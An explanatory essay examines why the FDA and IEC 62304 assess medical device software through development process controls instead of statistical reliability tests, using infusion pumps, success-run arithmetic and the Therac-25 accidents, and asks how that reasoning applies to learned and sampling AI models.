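# Why medical device regulators do not rely on statistical reliability testing for software, and whether their reasons hold for AI

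## Software faults, hardware wear and what a reliability test shows

Medical device manufacturers generally have to show that a device is safe and works as intended before they may sell it. For a mechanical part, they can do much of this by putting a sample of finished units through a test that simulates their working life, then calculating how reliable the rest of the production is likely to be. Regulators do not rely on this method for software. They look mainly at how the manufacturer specified, designed, reviewed, tested and changed the program, and the confidence they draw from this is called *process assurance*. The usual argument for this approach is that a program does not wear out, so every copy has the same faults. Some specialists in software reliability think this argument proves less than regulators suppose. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a reason to re-examine it, because engineers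 developed the argument for hand-written programs, and much of today's AI gets its behaviour from data.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. Its *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) sets out its expectations for software and includes a section titled "Software is Different from Hardware". The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) writes technical standards but cannot approve or ban devices. The safety agencies of many countries adopt its standards, according to the FDA's *Glossary of Computer System Software Development Terminology*. When a regulator recognises a standard, a manufacturer can offer compliance with it as part of the evidence for a device. The IEC's standard for medical device software is IEC 62304. The more general IEC 61508 covers electrical and electronic safety systems in any industry and is the source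 of many of the definitions engineers use.

### Faults and failures

A *fault* is an error in a program or design, and it is present whether or not it has shown itself. A *failure* is an occasion when the system does not do what it should. Infusion pumps deliver fluids such as drugs into a patient's body at a set rate. The FDA's *Examples of Reported Infusion Pump Problems* includes a software problem called "key bounce", in which the pump reads one keystroke as several. For example, a user enters a rate of 10 mL per hour and the pump registers 100. The fault is whatever in the program lets one press count twice, and the failure occurs when the pump takes 100 for 10.

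A fault can go a long time without causing a failure. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues call a fault dormant until it puts the system into a wrong internal state, and active once it does. Even then the user may notice nothing, because many wrong internal states never affect the output. A pump with the key-bounce fault could work correctly for months if nobody pressed a key in the way that triggers it, so its good record would not show that the program was sound.

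A program can also fail while following its specification exactly. Avižienis and colleagues count it as a failure when the specification did not properly describe what the system was for. The FDA's list of pump problems includes a similar case, in which the screen does not make clear which unit of weight to enter, and the user enters pounds where the pump needs kilograms. The pump will then calculate a dose for a patient of more than twice the real weight, even if its arithmetic is correct. Tests that compare the program with its specification would not catch this if the specification never mentioned the label on the screen.

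The IEC uses the word "fault" more broadly than software engineers usually do. In draft definitions for IEC 61508, the IEC (1997) applied it to any abnormal condition that may reduce a unit's ability to do its job, including a worn part as well as a wrong line of code. The narrower sense is the useful one for software, because software does not wear out.

### Random hardware failures and systematic failures

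The same draft divides all failures into two kinds. A *random hardware failure* occurs at a random time and results from degradation of the hardware, such as wear or fatigue. Manufactured parts differ slightly, so they fail after different lengths of service. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail, but the failure rate over many parts is fairly steady, so engineers can predict it.

The FDA describes, for example, how slightly misaligned tubing puts stress on an infusion pump's door and eventually cracks the hinge. One hinge may crack early, while another from the same mould and under the same stress may outlast the pump. Replacing a cracked hinge makes the pump about as good as it was before.

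A *systematic failure*, such as key bounce, results from a fault in the specification, design or a similar step, and it recurs whenever the same conditions recur. Under the IEC's definition, such a failure is related "in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or the procedures can remove. Repair without such a change usually leaves the cause in place. If a hospital swaps a pump with the key-bounce fault for another pump running the same program, the new pump has the same fault. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2015), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, adds that a person can reproduce the failure by deliberately applying the same conditions, but that some reproducible failures are not systematic.

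Hardware can have design faults too, so the division is not between hardware and software. The FDA's list includes a battery that overheats and fails early because of "a design issue". Every pump with that battery has the weakness, and replacing the battery with another of the same type does not remove it. If the designers had made the hinge too weak for the loads of ordinary use, its cracks would also come from a design fault, even though they would still appear at scattered times.

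Other cases fit neither definition well. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post to a system safety mailing list, pointed out that a stray particle of radiation can flip a bit in a computer's memory. This is a random physical event, but it does not degrade the hardware. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, noted that software failures are often hard to reproduce because they depend on conditions that are difficult to observe, such as what other programs on the same computer were doing at the time. Such a failure would recur if all those conditions recurred, but an engineer may never manage to recreate them.

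The important part of the IEC's text for regulators is its conclusion about measurement. The IEC says the rate of random hardware failures can be estimated with reasonable accuracy, but the rate of systematic failures cannot, because the events that lead to them are hard to predict. Littlewood, a researcher in software reliability at City University in London, rejects that inference and calls the pair of terms "very misleading". The way reliability tests on hardware work does give the IEC's position some support.

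### The success-run test

In a *success-run test*, a manufacturer tests a fixed number of units. If every unit passes, the manufacturer can claim a minimum reliability at a stated level of confidence.

Suppose that each unit passes with probability R, and that the result for one unit has no influence on the result for another. Two units then both pass with probability R × R, and n units all pass with probability Rⁿ. Now let R be the lowest reliability that the manufacturer wants to be able to claim. A product that falls short of it could still pass the whole test by luck, but with a probability below Rⁿ. The manufacturer picks a confidence level C and makes n large enough to hold the chance of a lucky pass down to 1 − C:

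Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives n ln(R) ≤ ln(1 − C). Since R is less than 1, ln(R) is negative, and dividing by it turns the inequality round:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For 95% confidence in 95% reliability, the formula gives ln(0.05) / ln(0.95), or −2.996 / −0.0513, which is about 58.4. The manufacturer rounds up to a whole number and tests 59 units. Direct calculation confirms this, since a product with exactly 95% reliability would get through 58 trials without a failure 5.1% of the time, just over the 5% limit, and through 59 trials 4.8% of the time.

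The method is common in industry. Quality Digest, a trade magazine, gives the same figure of 59, along with 22 units for 90% confidence in 90% reliability. Quality Magazine recommends the formula for choosing sample sizes when a manufacturer checks a production process. It starts from the harm a bad product could do to a patient. The more serious the harm, the higher the values of R and C a manufacturer would want. The required sample size rises quickly, and 95% confidence in 99% reliability takes 299 units.

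The 95% confidence means that a product below the required reliability would pass the test less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular product is good. A product can also exceed the required reliability and still be likely to fail the test. A part with a true reliability of 98%, comfortably above the target, would survive all 59 trials only about 30% of the time.

### Fifty-nine latches and fifty-nine copies

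The FDA's *Infusion Pump Risk Reduction Strategies for Clinical and Biomedical Engineers* lists damaged doors and latches among the causes of pump failures. In a syringe pump, which delivers a drug by slowly pushing the plunger of a syringe, a latch holds the syringe in place and may break before the pump reaches the end of its service life. A manufacturer could test the latches by taking 59 pumps at random from the production line and having a machine open and close each latch as often as hospital staff would over several years. If all 59 latches hold, the manufacturer can claim, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of the latches from that line would hold under the same treatment.

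The claim is modest, since it allows for up to one broken latch in twenty. But it is sound, because each latch is a separate piece of material with its own small flaws. The fifty-ninth could have snapped even though the first 58 had held, so testing it gave the manufacturer new information. Statisticians call this kind of test a Bernoulli trial, which has two possible outcomes and, like a coin toss, does not depend on the results of earlier trials.

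The claim also depends on whether the machine strains the latch the way a nurse's hand does. A test too gentle to break anything would produce 59 passes even if the latch were bad. *Attribute and Variables Demonstration Test Planning and Sample Size Determination* (2023) describes a recommendation that engineers testing components for fatigue run extra tests at loads well above those in the body, until the units fracture. Seeing where and how they break gives some assurance that the test reproduces a kind of loading that matters in patients.

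The manufacturer could run the same test on software. An engineer would install 59 copies of the program that turns keystrokes into an infusion rate and feed each copy the same recorded key presses. If all 59 correctly registered 10 mL per hour, putting n = 59 into the formula would again give 95% confidence in 95% reliability, but this time the claim would be worthless.

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, provide the notation to show why. They consider a program whose output depends only on its input d, and define a function that equals 1 if the output for d is correct and 0 if it is incorrect. They call the program's failures systematic when this function depends on d alone. The function then has one fixed value for each input, so 59 copies given the same input must either all pass or all fail.

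So the probability that all 59 copies pass is R, the probability that the first one passes, rather than R⁵⁹ as in the latch test. Suppose that the engineer picked the recording at random from the inputs the program meets, and that the program handles 95% of those inputs correctly. The program would then pass the 59-unit test 95% of the time, while latches of the same reliability would pass 4.8% of the time. With n = 1 in the formula, the confidence in 95% reliability is 5%. If the engineer picked the recording because it was convenient, even that figure has no basis. The engineer has repeated one trial 59 times, and the repetitions provide information about the copying and the computers but nothing further about the program.

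This reasoning assumes that the copies have the same starting state as well as the same code, with nothing left in memory from earlier use that could alter the output. Ladkin and Littlewood warn that establishing this for a real program on real hardware is an extensive task. If the starting states differ, the 59 runs might give different results, but they would hardly be the independent trials that the formula requires.

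The regulators' view rests on the intuition that testing more latches gives more evidence about the latch, while testing more copies of a program gives no more evidence about the program. But the example gives every copy the same input, and pumps in hospitals receive many different inputs. It leaves open whether 59 different inputs would count as 59 trials. Littlewood thinks they can when nobody knows which input will come next.

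Because testing more copies of a program adds no evidence, regulators look for evidence in the work that produced the program. *Verification* means confirming, at each stage of development, that the result meets that stage's requirements. *Validation* means confirming that the product meets the requirements of its specific intended use. Both include testing, along with reviews and other checks, but testers usually choose inputs to find faults rather than to estimate how often the program will fail.

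### Software that learns from data

All of this assumes that a person wrote the program's rules. *Learned software* gets its behaviour from parameters, often millions of numbers or more, which a training procedure fits to data. To make a program that looks for signs of disease in photographs of the retina, developers collect photographs that doctors have already labelled, rather than writing rules for what a diseased retina looks like. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters until the program's answers mostly agree with the labels. When the program later gives a wrong answer, there may be no faulty line of code for an engineer to find. Running the 59 copies on one photograph is still a single trial if the parameters stay fixed and the program always computes its answer in the same way.

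A *sampling model* is a learned model that draws its output at random. Many language models are sampling models. At each step the model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A hospital that asked such a model 59 times to summarise the same patient's record could get 57 accurate summaries and two that left out an allergy. Ladkin and Littlewood analyse only programs that give a single output for each input, and such a program could not produce this mix of summaries.

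## The FDA's reasons for controlling how software is developed

The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) describes programs that people write by hand from a detailed design and does not mention software that learns from data. The document is non-binding guidance, so manufacturers may take a different approach if it satisfies the law. However, the law has generally required them to validate device software since June 1997.

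Controlling development largely means keeping written records that link each thing the device must do to the test that checks it. To prevent key bounce, the pump fault in which one keystroke counts as several, a manufacturer following the FDA's advice would first write down a requirement that the pump register each key press once. Designers would decide how to meet it, perhaps by having the program ignore a second signal that arrives within a few hundredths of a second. Programmers would write the code, and ideally someone else would inspect it. A tester would then press the keys in ways likely to cause errors. The manufacturer would also carry out what the FDA calls traceability analysis, checking that every requirement is linked to part of the design, some code and a test, and that all the code is linked to the design. This can reveal requirements that nobody implemented and code that the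 design doesn't call for.

### How software differs from hardware

The FDA gives nine reasons for treating software differently from hardware. The first is that the vast majority of software problems come from errors in design and development. The quality of a pump's hinge depends on its design, but also on the plastic, the mould and the worker who fitted it. Manufacturing a program only means copying it, and anyone can check a copy against the original. The FDA says it is easy to make thousands of copies that "function exactly the same as the original", and that the hard part is getting the original right.

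The next reason is branching, where a program does different things depending on its input. Branching makes even short programs hard to understand fully and makes complete testing impractical. If a pump's program makes 30 yes-or-no decisions in a row, and every combination of answers can occur, there are 2³⁰ paths through the program, or about a billion. A computer running a thousand tests a second would need 12 days to try them all. With 60 decisions, it would need more than 36 million years. Testing every path once could still miss errors, because a path that works for some numbers might fail for others.

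Branching also allows faults to stay dormant, because a program may rarely run the code that contains them. The FDA warns that such faults can surface long after a product goes on sale, and that software fails without advance warning. Technicians who inspect hardware regularly can prevent some failures by replacing worn parts, such as a hinge that has loosened but not yet broken, but software has no equivalent of this preventive maintenance.

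A program does not wear out, and it may improve with age as people find and remove its faults. The FDA adds that updates can introduce new faults that undo some of the improvement. A change that looks trivial can cause serious trouble in a distant part of the program. For example, a programmer might change the unit in which one routine stores the infusion rate without noticing that an alarm routine reads the same number and expects the old unit. The FDA argues that software needs more control than hardware, although managers may think it needs less because it is so easy to change. The agency's reason is that a fault introduced during development may be very hard to detect afterwards.

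The remaining reasons are about how companies organise their work. Programmers change jobs often, so the people who maintain a program may not have written it, and they need accurate documentation. Software components have also been less standardised than hardware components, and developers who combine ready-made components have to take care over how they fit together.

Only some of these reasons count against statistical testing. Because software is easily copied, testing many identical copies provides little more evidence than testing one, as the example of the 59 pumps showed. Frequent changes limit how long any test result stays valid. Branching rules out testing every path, but a tester can estimate how often a program fails without doing so, just as a pollster can estimate a vote without asking every voter. Staff turnover is a good reason to keep records, but it does not affect whether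 anyone can measure a failure rate.

The FDA concludes from all nine that software engineering needs "an even greater level of managerial scrutiny and control" than hardware engineering. It does not say that nobody can measure the reliability of software, and it never claims in the document that software fails deterministically. That wording comes from the IEC's definition of a systematic failure. The FDA comes closest to it in its remark about copies, but that remark compares one copy with another and leaves open whether a single copy always gives the same answer to the same input.

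### Recalls caused by changes

The FDA supports its concern about changes with an analysis of 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998. It attributed 242 of them (7.7%) to software failures, and found that in 192 of those (79%) the fault was introduced by a change made after the product was first produced and distributed. Even a perfect test of the original version could not have prevented those 192 recalls, because the fault was not there yet. This is a strong argument for controlling changes, however a manufacturer tests the first version.

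The figures do not show how risky a typical change is, because the FDA does not report how many changes manufacturers made without trouble. They also do not show how well process assurance works. The FDA calls validation and good engineering practice "a principal means of avoiding such defects", but does not compare companies that followed these practices with those that did not. Most of the period the figures cover was also before June 1997, when the legal requirement to validate took effect.

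*Software Quality Lessons from Medical Device Failure Data* (Wallace and Kuhn, 1999), a second analysis of FDA recall records, seems at first to contradict the 79%. Wallace and Kuhn found that 165 of the 2,792 recalls in fiscal years 1983 to 1991, or about 6%, were software recalls. They then examined software recalls up to 1997 and could identify the type of fault in 342 of them. Logic errors made up 43% and calculation errors 24%, while only 6% were classed as "change impact".

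The FDA classified faults by when they had entered the software, while Wallace and Kuhn classified them by type. Wallace and Kuhn used "change impact" only for changes that caused problems elsewhere. If a programmer had made an incorrect change to the way a device counted something, and only the counting was affected, they classified the fault under calculation. A large share of their logic and calculation faults could therefore have come from changes. Their records were often too brief to show where a fault had started, and they suspected that some of the faults they classified as logic errors were mistakes in the requirements. None of the failures they studied had caused a death or serious injury.

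### Why testing is not enough

The FDA says manufacturers should concentrate on preventing faults instead of trying to "test quality into" a program after writing it. Testing can only find faults that are already in the program, and it will miss some. The FDA calls testing necessary but says that in most cases testing alone cannot establish that software is fit for its intended use. It recommends a mixture of methods that depends on factors such as the size of the project, the programming language and the risk.

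No single measure shows that testing is complete. Engineers measure *coverage*, the share of a program that their tests have exercised. Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement at least once. The FDA considers this insufficient. If nobody wrote the code that stops a pump when its syringe is empty, the tests can run every existing statement without revealing the omission.

Decision coverage is stricter and requires tests in which each decision in the program comes out both ways. The FDA regards it as the minimum for most products but not enough where a failure would be especially serious. Suppose a pump should sound an alarm if its battery is low or its tube is blocked. Two tests would achieve decision coverage, one with a low battery and one with nothing wrong. The alarm sounds in the first and stays silent in the second, but neither test checks a blocked tube. Condition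 coverage would require a test in which the tube is blocked. The strictest measure, path coverage, requires a test of every route through the program, which is usually impossible because there are too many.

The FDA warns that when software testing finds no errors, the reason may be that "the testing was superficial". In a success-run test, however, an unbroken series of passes is the evidence of reliability that the manufacturer wants. Passes are stronger evidence in a success-run test because testers choose their cases differently.

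### Tests that look for errors

According to the FDA, a good test case "has a high probability of exposing an error", and a successful test is one that finds an error. The FDA says that testing only the usual cases is insufficient. Suppose a pump should accept rates from 0.1 to 999 mL per hour. Most infusions might run at ordinary rates such as 50 or 100, but a tester who followed the FDA's advice would also try 0, 0.1, 999 and 1,000, because programmers often make mistakes at the limits of a range. The tester might also enter letters instead of numbers, or unplug the pump halfway through a key press.

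This is a sensible way to find faults, but the results cannot go into the success-run formula, which needs trials that represent how people use the product. If a tester deliberately tries 40 awkward inputs and the pump fails on two, that does not mean 5% of infusions will go wrong, because nurses may hardly ever enter similar inputs. If the pump passes all 40, that does not establish a minimum reliability either, because the inputs were not drawn at random from real use and may have missed a fault that affects an ordinary infusion rate.

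The FDA also uses the word "confidence" differently from a statistician. It describes validation as largely a matter of developing a "level of confidence" that the device meets its requirements and its users' expectations. Manufacturers develop this confidence from measures such as the defects found in the specifications, estimates of how many defects remain, and how much of the program their tests have covered. The more dangerous a failure would be, the more confidence they need. The FDA gives no formula for combining these measures and no scale for the result.

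The FDA's level of confidence is a judgement, whereas the 95% confidence in a success-run test is calculated. Two competent reviewers could read the same development records and reach different conclusions. The FDA recognises this problem, noting that a developer "cannot test forever" and that it is hard to know how much evidence is enough.

A better count of the remaining defects would not give a manufacturer the failure rate, which also depends on how often users trigger each defect. A program with ten defects that almost no input triggers may fail less often than a program with one defect that affects a common setting.

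### Where the FDA accepts statistical testing

The FDA does see a use for statistical testing of software. In its advice to developers, it admits that when tests are chosen in the usual ways, it is difficult to link their completion to a product's reliability. A manufacturer may have covered every decision in the code and tested every function in the specification and still not know how often the program will fail. The FDA then says that advanced methods such as statistical testing "can be employed to provide further assurance" that a program is dependable.

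In statistical testing, a computer generates a large number of inputs at random from an *operational profile*, which is the probability distribution of a system's inputs and conditions in actual use. If nurses start 2% of infusions while the pump is running on its battery, about 2% of the test infusions should start that way. This gives a manufacturer test cases that are representative of actual use, which testing for errors does not provide.

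The FDA's idea of a profile is broader than this, because it allows profiles of hazardous or malicious use as well as expected use. Inputs that imitate an attacker can expose weaknesses, but testers cannot use them to estimate how often a pump will fail on an ordinary ward. The benefits the FDA mentions also mainly concern finding faults. Random inputs may produce rare combinations of conditions that the designers and testers did not think of, and they exercise much of the program's code. The FDA does not explain how to calculate a failure rate from the results or how many tests a manufacturer would need.

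Under the FDA's guidance, manufacturers should complete the tests based on the code and on the specification before they begin statistical testing, because statistical testing needs a stable program. If programmers are still correcting faults every week, a thousand tests passed last week apply only to an earlier version of the program.

Other signs suggest that the FDA considers software reliability measurable. It lists reliability among the performance requirements that a software specification typically contains, and mentions "reliability measurements" as part of testing a complete system. For more on kinds of testing, it refers readers to the *Handbook of Software Reliability Engineering*, among other works. So the FDA permits manufacturers to measure reliability statistically and sees some value in it, but as an addition to process assurance. A good statistical result could not make up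 for a missing specification, because the FDA considers it impossible to validate software without one.

### Therac-25 and numbers for software safety

The history of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), helps explain why many safety engineers distrust numerical claims about software. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses to six people (Leveson, 2017, *The Therac-25*), some of whom died. The standard account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993).

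The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. Producing X-rays required an electron beam with about 100 times as much current as electron treatment, and a filter absorbed much of the radiation before it reached the patient. A turntable moved the right equipment into the path of the beam. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient could receive the intense beam without the filter. Such machines traditionally had electromechanical safety devices, called interlocks, to prevent this, but the Therac-25 replaced many of them with software checks.

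In July 1985, a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, was being treated when the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed, as operators routinely did, and the same thing happened several more times. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received a radiation dose of 13,000 to 17,000 rads. A typical single treatment delivers about 200 rads.

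AECL could not reproduce the failure. It suspected one of the small switches that sensed the turntable's position, so it changed the way the machine read them. It then told hospitals that its analysis showed an improvement in the hazard rate of "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000. Four of the six overdoses came after these changes. Leveson and Turner think that software, not the switch, probably caused the Hamilton overdose, because that overdose closely resembled a later one that investigators traced to a software error.

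They suggest that AECL may have got its figure by combining the failure probabilities of a switch and other safety devices. However AECL calculated it, the figure left out the software, and it looked precise because it covered only the parts that were easy to quantify. AECL's first safety analysis of the machine had also left out the software, although the machine depended almost entirely on software for safety.

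After the accidents, AECL carried out another analysis, and this time it included a probability of software failure. It used fault trees, diagrams that work backwards from a hazard to the combinations of events that could cause it. Engineers can calculate the probability of the hazard from the probabilities of those events. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to the 1993 article, reports that AECL gave software events a "generic failure rate" of 10⁻⁴ per hour, or one failure in 10,000 hours, based on the past performance of the machine's software. Leveson and Turner object that AECL used one rate for every kind of software error, which they compare to assuming that every part of a car fails equally often. AECL acknowledged in its report that the results of many of the fault trees depended on the rate it had chosen.

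AECL did not rely on that number alone. It hired a consultant to inspect the parts of the code that controlled the most serious hazards. For two of them, beam scanning and energy selection, the inspection could not give high confidence, partly because the code was so complex. AECL therefore added interlocks that did not depend on the computer, which made the machine safer without requiring an estimate of how often the software would fail.

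The accidents also show why a long record of trouble-free use can mislead. The machines had run for thousands of hours in the factory and in hospitals without an accident. Ed Miller, an FDA official who worked on the case, wrote in 1987 that the overdoses he discussed happened only when the operator acted within very narrow windows of time. In a passage Leveson and Turner quote, he said software testing was unlikely to find every error of this kind, so designers had to prevent failures from having catastrophic results.

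Leveson has since gone further, saying that nobody can assess the probability that a specific software flaw will lead to a serious loss. Even if that were possible, she argues, it would take so much knowledge of the flaw that the engineers could simply fix it. She adds that in every software-related accident she investigated or read about over 30 years, someone had used a probabilistic assessment to argue that the accident could not happen.

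This record is less conclusive than it seems, because she looked only at accidents. A system that had a correct risk assessment and never hurt anyone would not have come to her attention. Even if her argument about specific flaws is correct, a manufacturer may still be able to estimate how often a whole program fails, for any reason, in ordinary use. The Therac-25 case is evidence against estimates that leave out the software or treat all its failures alike. But AECL never tested the machine on inputs drawn at random from an operational profile, so the case does not show that a properly measured failure rate would be wrong.

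Leveson also criticises process assurance as regulators practise it, and calls the current regulation of medical device software weak. She argues that nearly all standards for safety-critical software concentrate on whether a program meets its requirements, while almost all software-related accidents come from flaws in the requirements. The FDA partly addresses this problem in its guidance by telling manufacturers to check that the specifications meet users' needs and to evaluate the requirements before designing anything. But a manufacturer can document every step of that work and still fail to anticipate a dangerous situation.

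The Therac-25 accidents may have influenced the FDA's decision to control how software is developed, but its 2002 guidance does not mention them. Leveson and Turner report that after the accidents the FDA moved to extend its procedures and guidelines to software. The 2002 guidance also lists Leveson's book *Safeware* as a reference, and the book's appendix "Medical Devices" covers the accidents.

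### The rules in 2026

Most of the 2002 guidance is still current, but the regulation behind it has changed. The Quality Management System Regulation, which took effect on 2 February 2026, replaced most of the FDA's own quality management requirements for device manufacturers with those of an international standard, ISO 13485. The FDA considers the two sets of requirements substantially similar overall. It has added a note to the front of the 2002 guidance encouraging manufacturers to check the new regulation, since some of the legal provisions the guidance cites no longer exist.

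The FDA has also replaced the section of the guidance on software that manufacturers use to make devices and run their quality systems, such as programs that control a sterilising machine or track complaints. Craven (2025), in *FDA finalizes device production and quality system software guidance*, reported the first final version of the replacement, and the FDA issued the current one, *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), on 3 February 2026. In it, the FDA asks manufacturers to match their effort to the risk that a software failure would pose to the device's safety or quality. They may use less formal methods, including unscripted tests, where these are enough. For the software in the device itself, the FDA still refers manufacturers to the 2002 guidance, and it repeats the view that testing alone is often insufficient.

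*Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions*, which the FDA issued in June 2023, sets out what software documentation a manufacturer should send the FDA before selling a device. It has two levels of documentation, Basic and Enhanced. A manufacturer should provide the Enhanced set if a failure or flaw in the software could create a hazardous situation with a probable risk of death or serious injury, before taking account of any measures that reduce the risk. A pump whose software could deliver ten times the intended dose of a powerful drug would therefore normally need the Enhanced set even if it had an independent cut-off. The Enhanced set includes the detailed software design and the full results of tests on individual parts of the program, while the Basic set requires full test results only for the complete system.

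## IEC 62304: assuming failure and grading the process by possible harm

When the FDA decides how much documentation to ask for, it considers how badly a software failure could hurt someone. IEC 62304 applies the same idea to development, so the more harm a program could do, the more work its developers must put into designing and checking it. The FDA recognises the standard, and China has an identical one, according to Team-NB's *Frequently Asked Questions related to the Implementation of EN 62304:2006* (2013). Team-NB is an association of notified bodies, the organisations that assess medical devices in Europe.

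The first edition of IEC 62304 (IEC, 2006) sets out processes for planning, designing, testing and maintaining software. An assessor decides whether a manufacturer complies by inspecting its documents and how it carried out the processes. A manufacturer can therefore comply without measuring how often its software fails. The IEC considers maintenance as important as development, because many incidents in the field are related to servicing and poor updates. This fits the FDA's finding that changes caused most software recalls.

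### The assumption that software will fail

The usual evidence that regulators reject failure rates for software is two statements from the 2006 edition, both quoted by the Johner Institute, a German consultancy for device manufacturers. The IEC wrote that there was "no agreement" on how to determine the probability of software failures "using traditional statistical methods". It also required manufacturers to assume that the probability of software failing to behave as specified was 100% if that failure could result in a hazard.

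The Johner Institute quotes the German edition, and its English wording varies slightly between passages. But Team-NB describes the rule the same way, and the group that developed the standard reviewed Team-NB's answers.

The IEC reported only that experts had not agreed on a statistical method, not that no method could work. It had gone further in its draft definitions for IEC 61508, where it denied that anyone could accurately predict the rate of systematic failures. IEC committees work by consensus, so disagreement among experts is a good reason for them to leave a method out of a standard, but it does not show that the method is unsound.

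The IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), usually known as Amendment 1, replaced the clause that contained the 100% rule. It has a flowchart for assigning a *software safety class*, the grade (A, B or C) that sets how much process assurance a manufacturer must provide. The Johner Institute quotes the accompanying line, "Probability of a software failure shall be assumed to be 1". It points out that the line applies only to choosing the class, and concludes that manufacturers may use more realistic probabilities elsewhere, for example when they estimate the risks of a finished device. The IEC was already working on a second edition in 2015, but according to its website, it will leave the amended text unchanged until 2026.

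### From software failure to harm

The IEC refers manufacturers to ISO 14971, the international standard on managing medical device risks, for how to analyze risk. In that standard, *risk* means the probability of harm combined with its severity. A *hazard* is anything that could cause harm, such as a powerful drug, and a *hazardous situation* is one in which somebody is exposed to a hazard.

BSI's *Guidance on the application of ISO 14971 to medical device software* points out that software is not itself a hazard. It can, however, contribute to a sequence of events that harms a patient, such as one that ends with the patient receiving too much of a drug. Much of software risk management consists of finding these sequences and the points where something could interrupt them.

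Christian Kaestner, a member of the IEC 62304 project team, explains in Medical Device HQ's *Medical device software risk management and IEC 62304 terminology* that P1 is the probability of a hazardous situation and P2 is the probability that the situation then leads to harm. Multiplying them gives the probability of harm.

Suppose that key bounce makes an infusion pump read 10 mL per hour as 100. Nurses notice the wrong rate on the screen half the time and correct it before starting the infusion. In the other half, the patient receives ten times the intended dose, and half of these patients die. If the manufacturer takes the software failure as certain, the calculation is:

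P1 = 1 × 0.5 = 0.5

P2 = 0.5

Probability of death = P1 × P2 = 0.25

The probability of the software failure is 100%, but the probability of death is 25% because two more things have to go wrong after the software fails. In Medical Device HQ's *An overview of the IEC 62304 standard and software safety classifications*, Kaestner says that many people miss this distinction, and he calls the idea that the probability of harm must be 100% one of the most misunderstood in the field.

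His example is a program that recommends one of five drugs. Suppose the program is certain to fail and 1% of patients are allergic to drug A. If the failed program always recommends drug A, P1 is 100% and the probability of an allergic reaction is 1%. If it picks one of the five drugs at random, P1 is 20% and the probability falls to 0.2%. To be safe, a manufacturer could assume that the program always picks drug A.

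In *Probability of Occurrence* (Bills and O'Leary, 2023), an exchange on a forum for regulatory specialists, O'Leary argues that the two probabilities are a teaching aid and that nobody should use them in practice. He notes that they come from an annex to ISO 14971 that creates no requirements. But the annex does make clear that a failure and an injury are separate events, and the classification in IEC 62304 depends on that distinction.

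### An infusion pump in class C

Suppose the pump delivers a strong opioid after surgery, at prescribed rates of up to 12 mL per hour. Its manufacturer chooses a class using the IEC's flowchart, which LDRA, a company that sells software testing tools, reproduces in a briefing. The software starts in class C and would move to class A if its failure could not lead to a hazardous situation. Key bounce could cause an overdose, so the software does not qualify for class A.

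The manufacturer next considers any risk controls outside the software, and at this stage the pump has none. It then assumes the software will fail and asks whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A 25% chance of death is not acceptable, so the class depends on how serious the harm could be. Software that could cause death or serious injury is class C, and software that could cause only lesser injuries is class B. The IEC counts an injury as serious if it is life-threatening, causes permanent damage, or needs medical or surgical treatment to prevent permanent damage. An opioid overdose can stop a patient's breathing, so the pump's software stays in class C.

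The manufacturer never asks how often key bounce occurs. The software would be in class C even after ten million infusions without an overdose.

The manufacturer could add a flow limiter, a narrow passage in the tubing that lets through no more than 15 mL per hour. The limiter contains no software and works whatever rate the program sets. If key bounce turned 10 into 100, the patient would get at most 15 mL per hour, 50% more than prescribed. The manufacturer's medical advisers might expect this to cause nausea and drowsiness but no serious injury. The software would then move to class B if the manufacturer considered even that risk unacceptable, and could move to class A if it considered the risk acceptable.

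The flow limiter has to be reliable too, but it is hardware, so the manufacturer can test a sample of limiters as it does with the latches. The manufacturer gets credit for the limiter's measured reliability but not for the program's.

The class depends on the worst case, so the manufacturer also has to consider other ways the software could fail. A flow limiter does not help a patient whose pump stops. A patient receiving a painkiller may only be in pain until a nurse arrives, but a patient receiving a drug that keeps up blood pressure could die. Software that could stop a pump delivering the blood pressure drug would remain in class C until the manufacturer controlled that risk as well, perhaps with an independent alarm.

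Before 2015, the flow limiter could have lowered the software's safety class by only one level. Team-NB explained that only hardware could lower the class, so a warning in the manual, review by a doctor, or a protective system that contained software did not count. The IEC now also accepts health care procedures, independent software and other means.

Accepting independent software as a safeguard is in tension with the assumption that software always fails. A manufacturer that uses one program to guard against errors in another has to rely on the protective program to work while assuming that the other will fail.

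### What each class requires

The class determines which tasks the manufacturer must carry out. These are the main differences under Amendment 1:

| | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible harm, after controls outside the software | None, or the risk is acceptable | Injury that is not serious, with unacceptable risk | Death or serious injury, with unacceptable risk |
| Design | No duty to divide the program into units | Divide the program into units | As for B, plus a detailed design for every unit and for the connections between them |
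| Unit verification | Not required | Check each unit by planned methods | As for B, plus extra acceptance criteria where they apply, such as the correct order of events and the handling of faults |
| Testing | Test the complete software against its requirements, and retest after changes | As for A, plus checks on how the units work together | As for B |

The 2006 edition required tests of the complete software only for classes B and C, and Amendment 1 extended them to class A. In classes B and C, manufacturers must also identify the kinds of defect their programming technology tends to introduce, and document evidence that these defects do not lead to unacceptable risk.

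If the opioid pump's software moved from class C to class B, the manufacturer would no longer have to write a detailed design for each unit or apply the extra acceptance criteria, but it would still have to check the unit that reads the keys. In class A, it could treat the program as a whole and test only that. Even in class C, a manufacturer does not have to estimate how often its software fails, and the IEC does not set a target failure rate. The grading assumes that more careful development leaves fewer dangerous faults, which is plausible, but the IEC does not quantify the effect.

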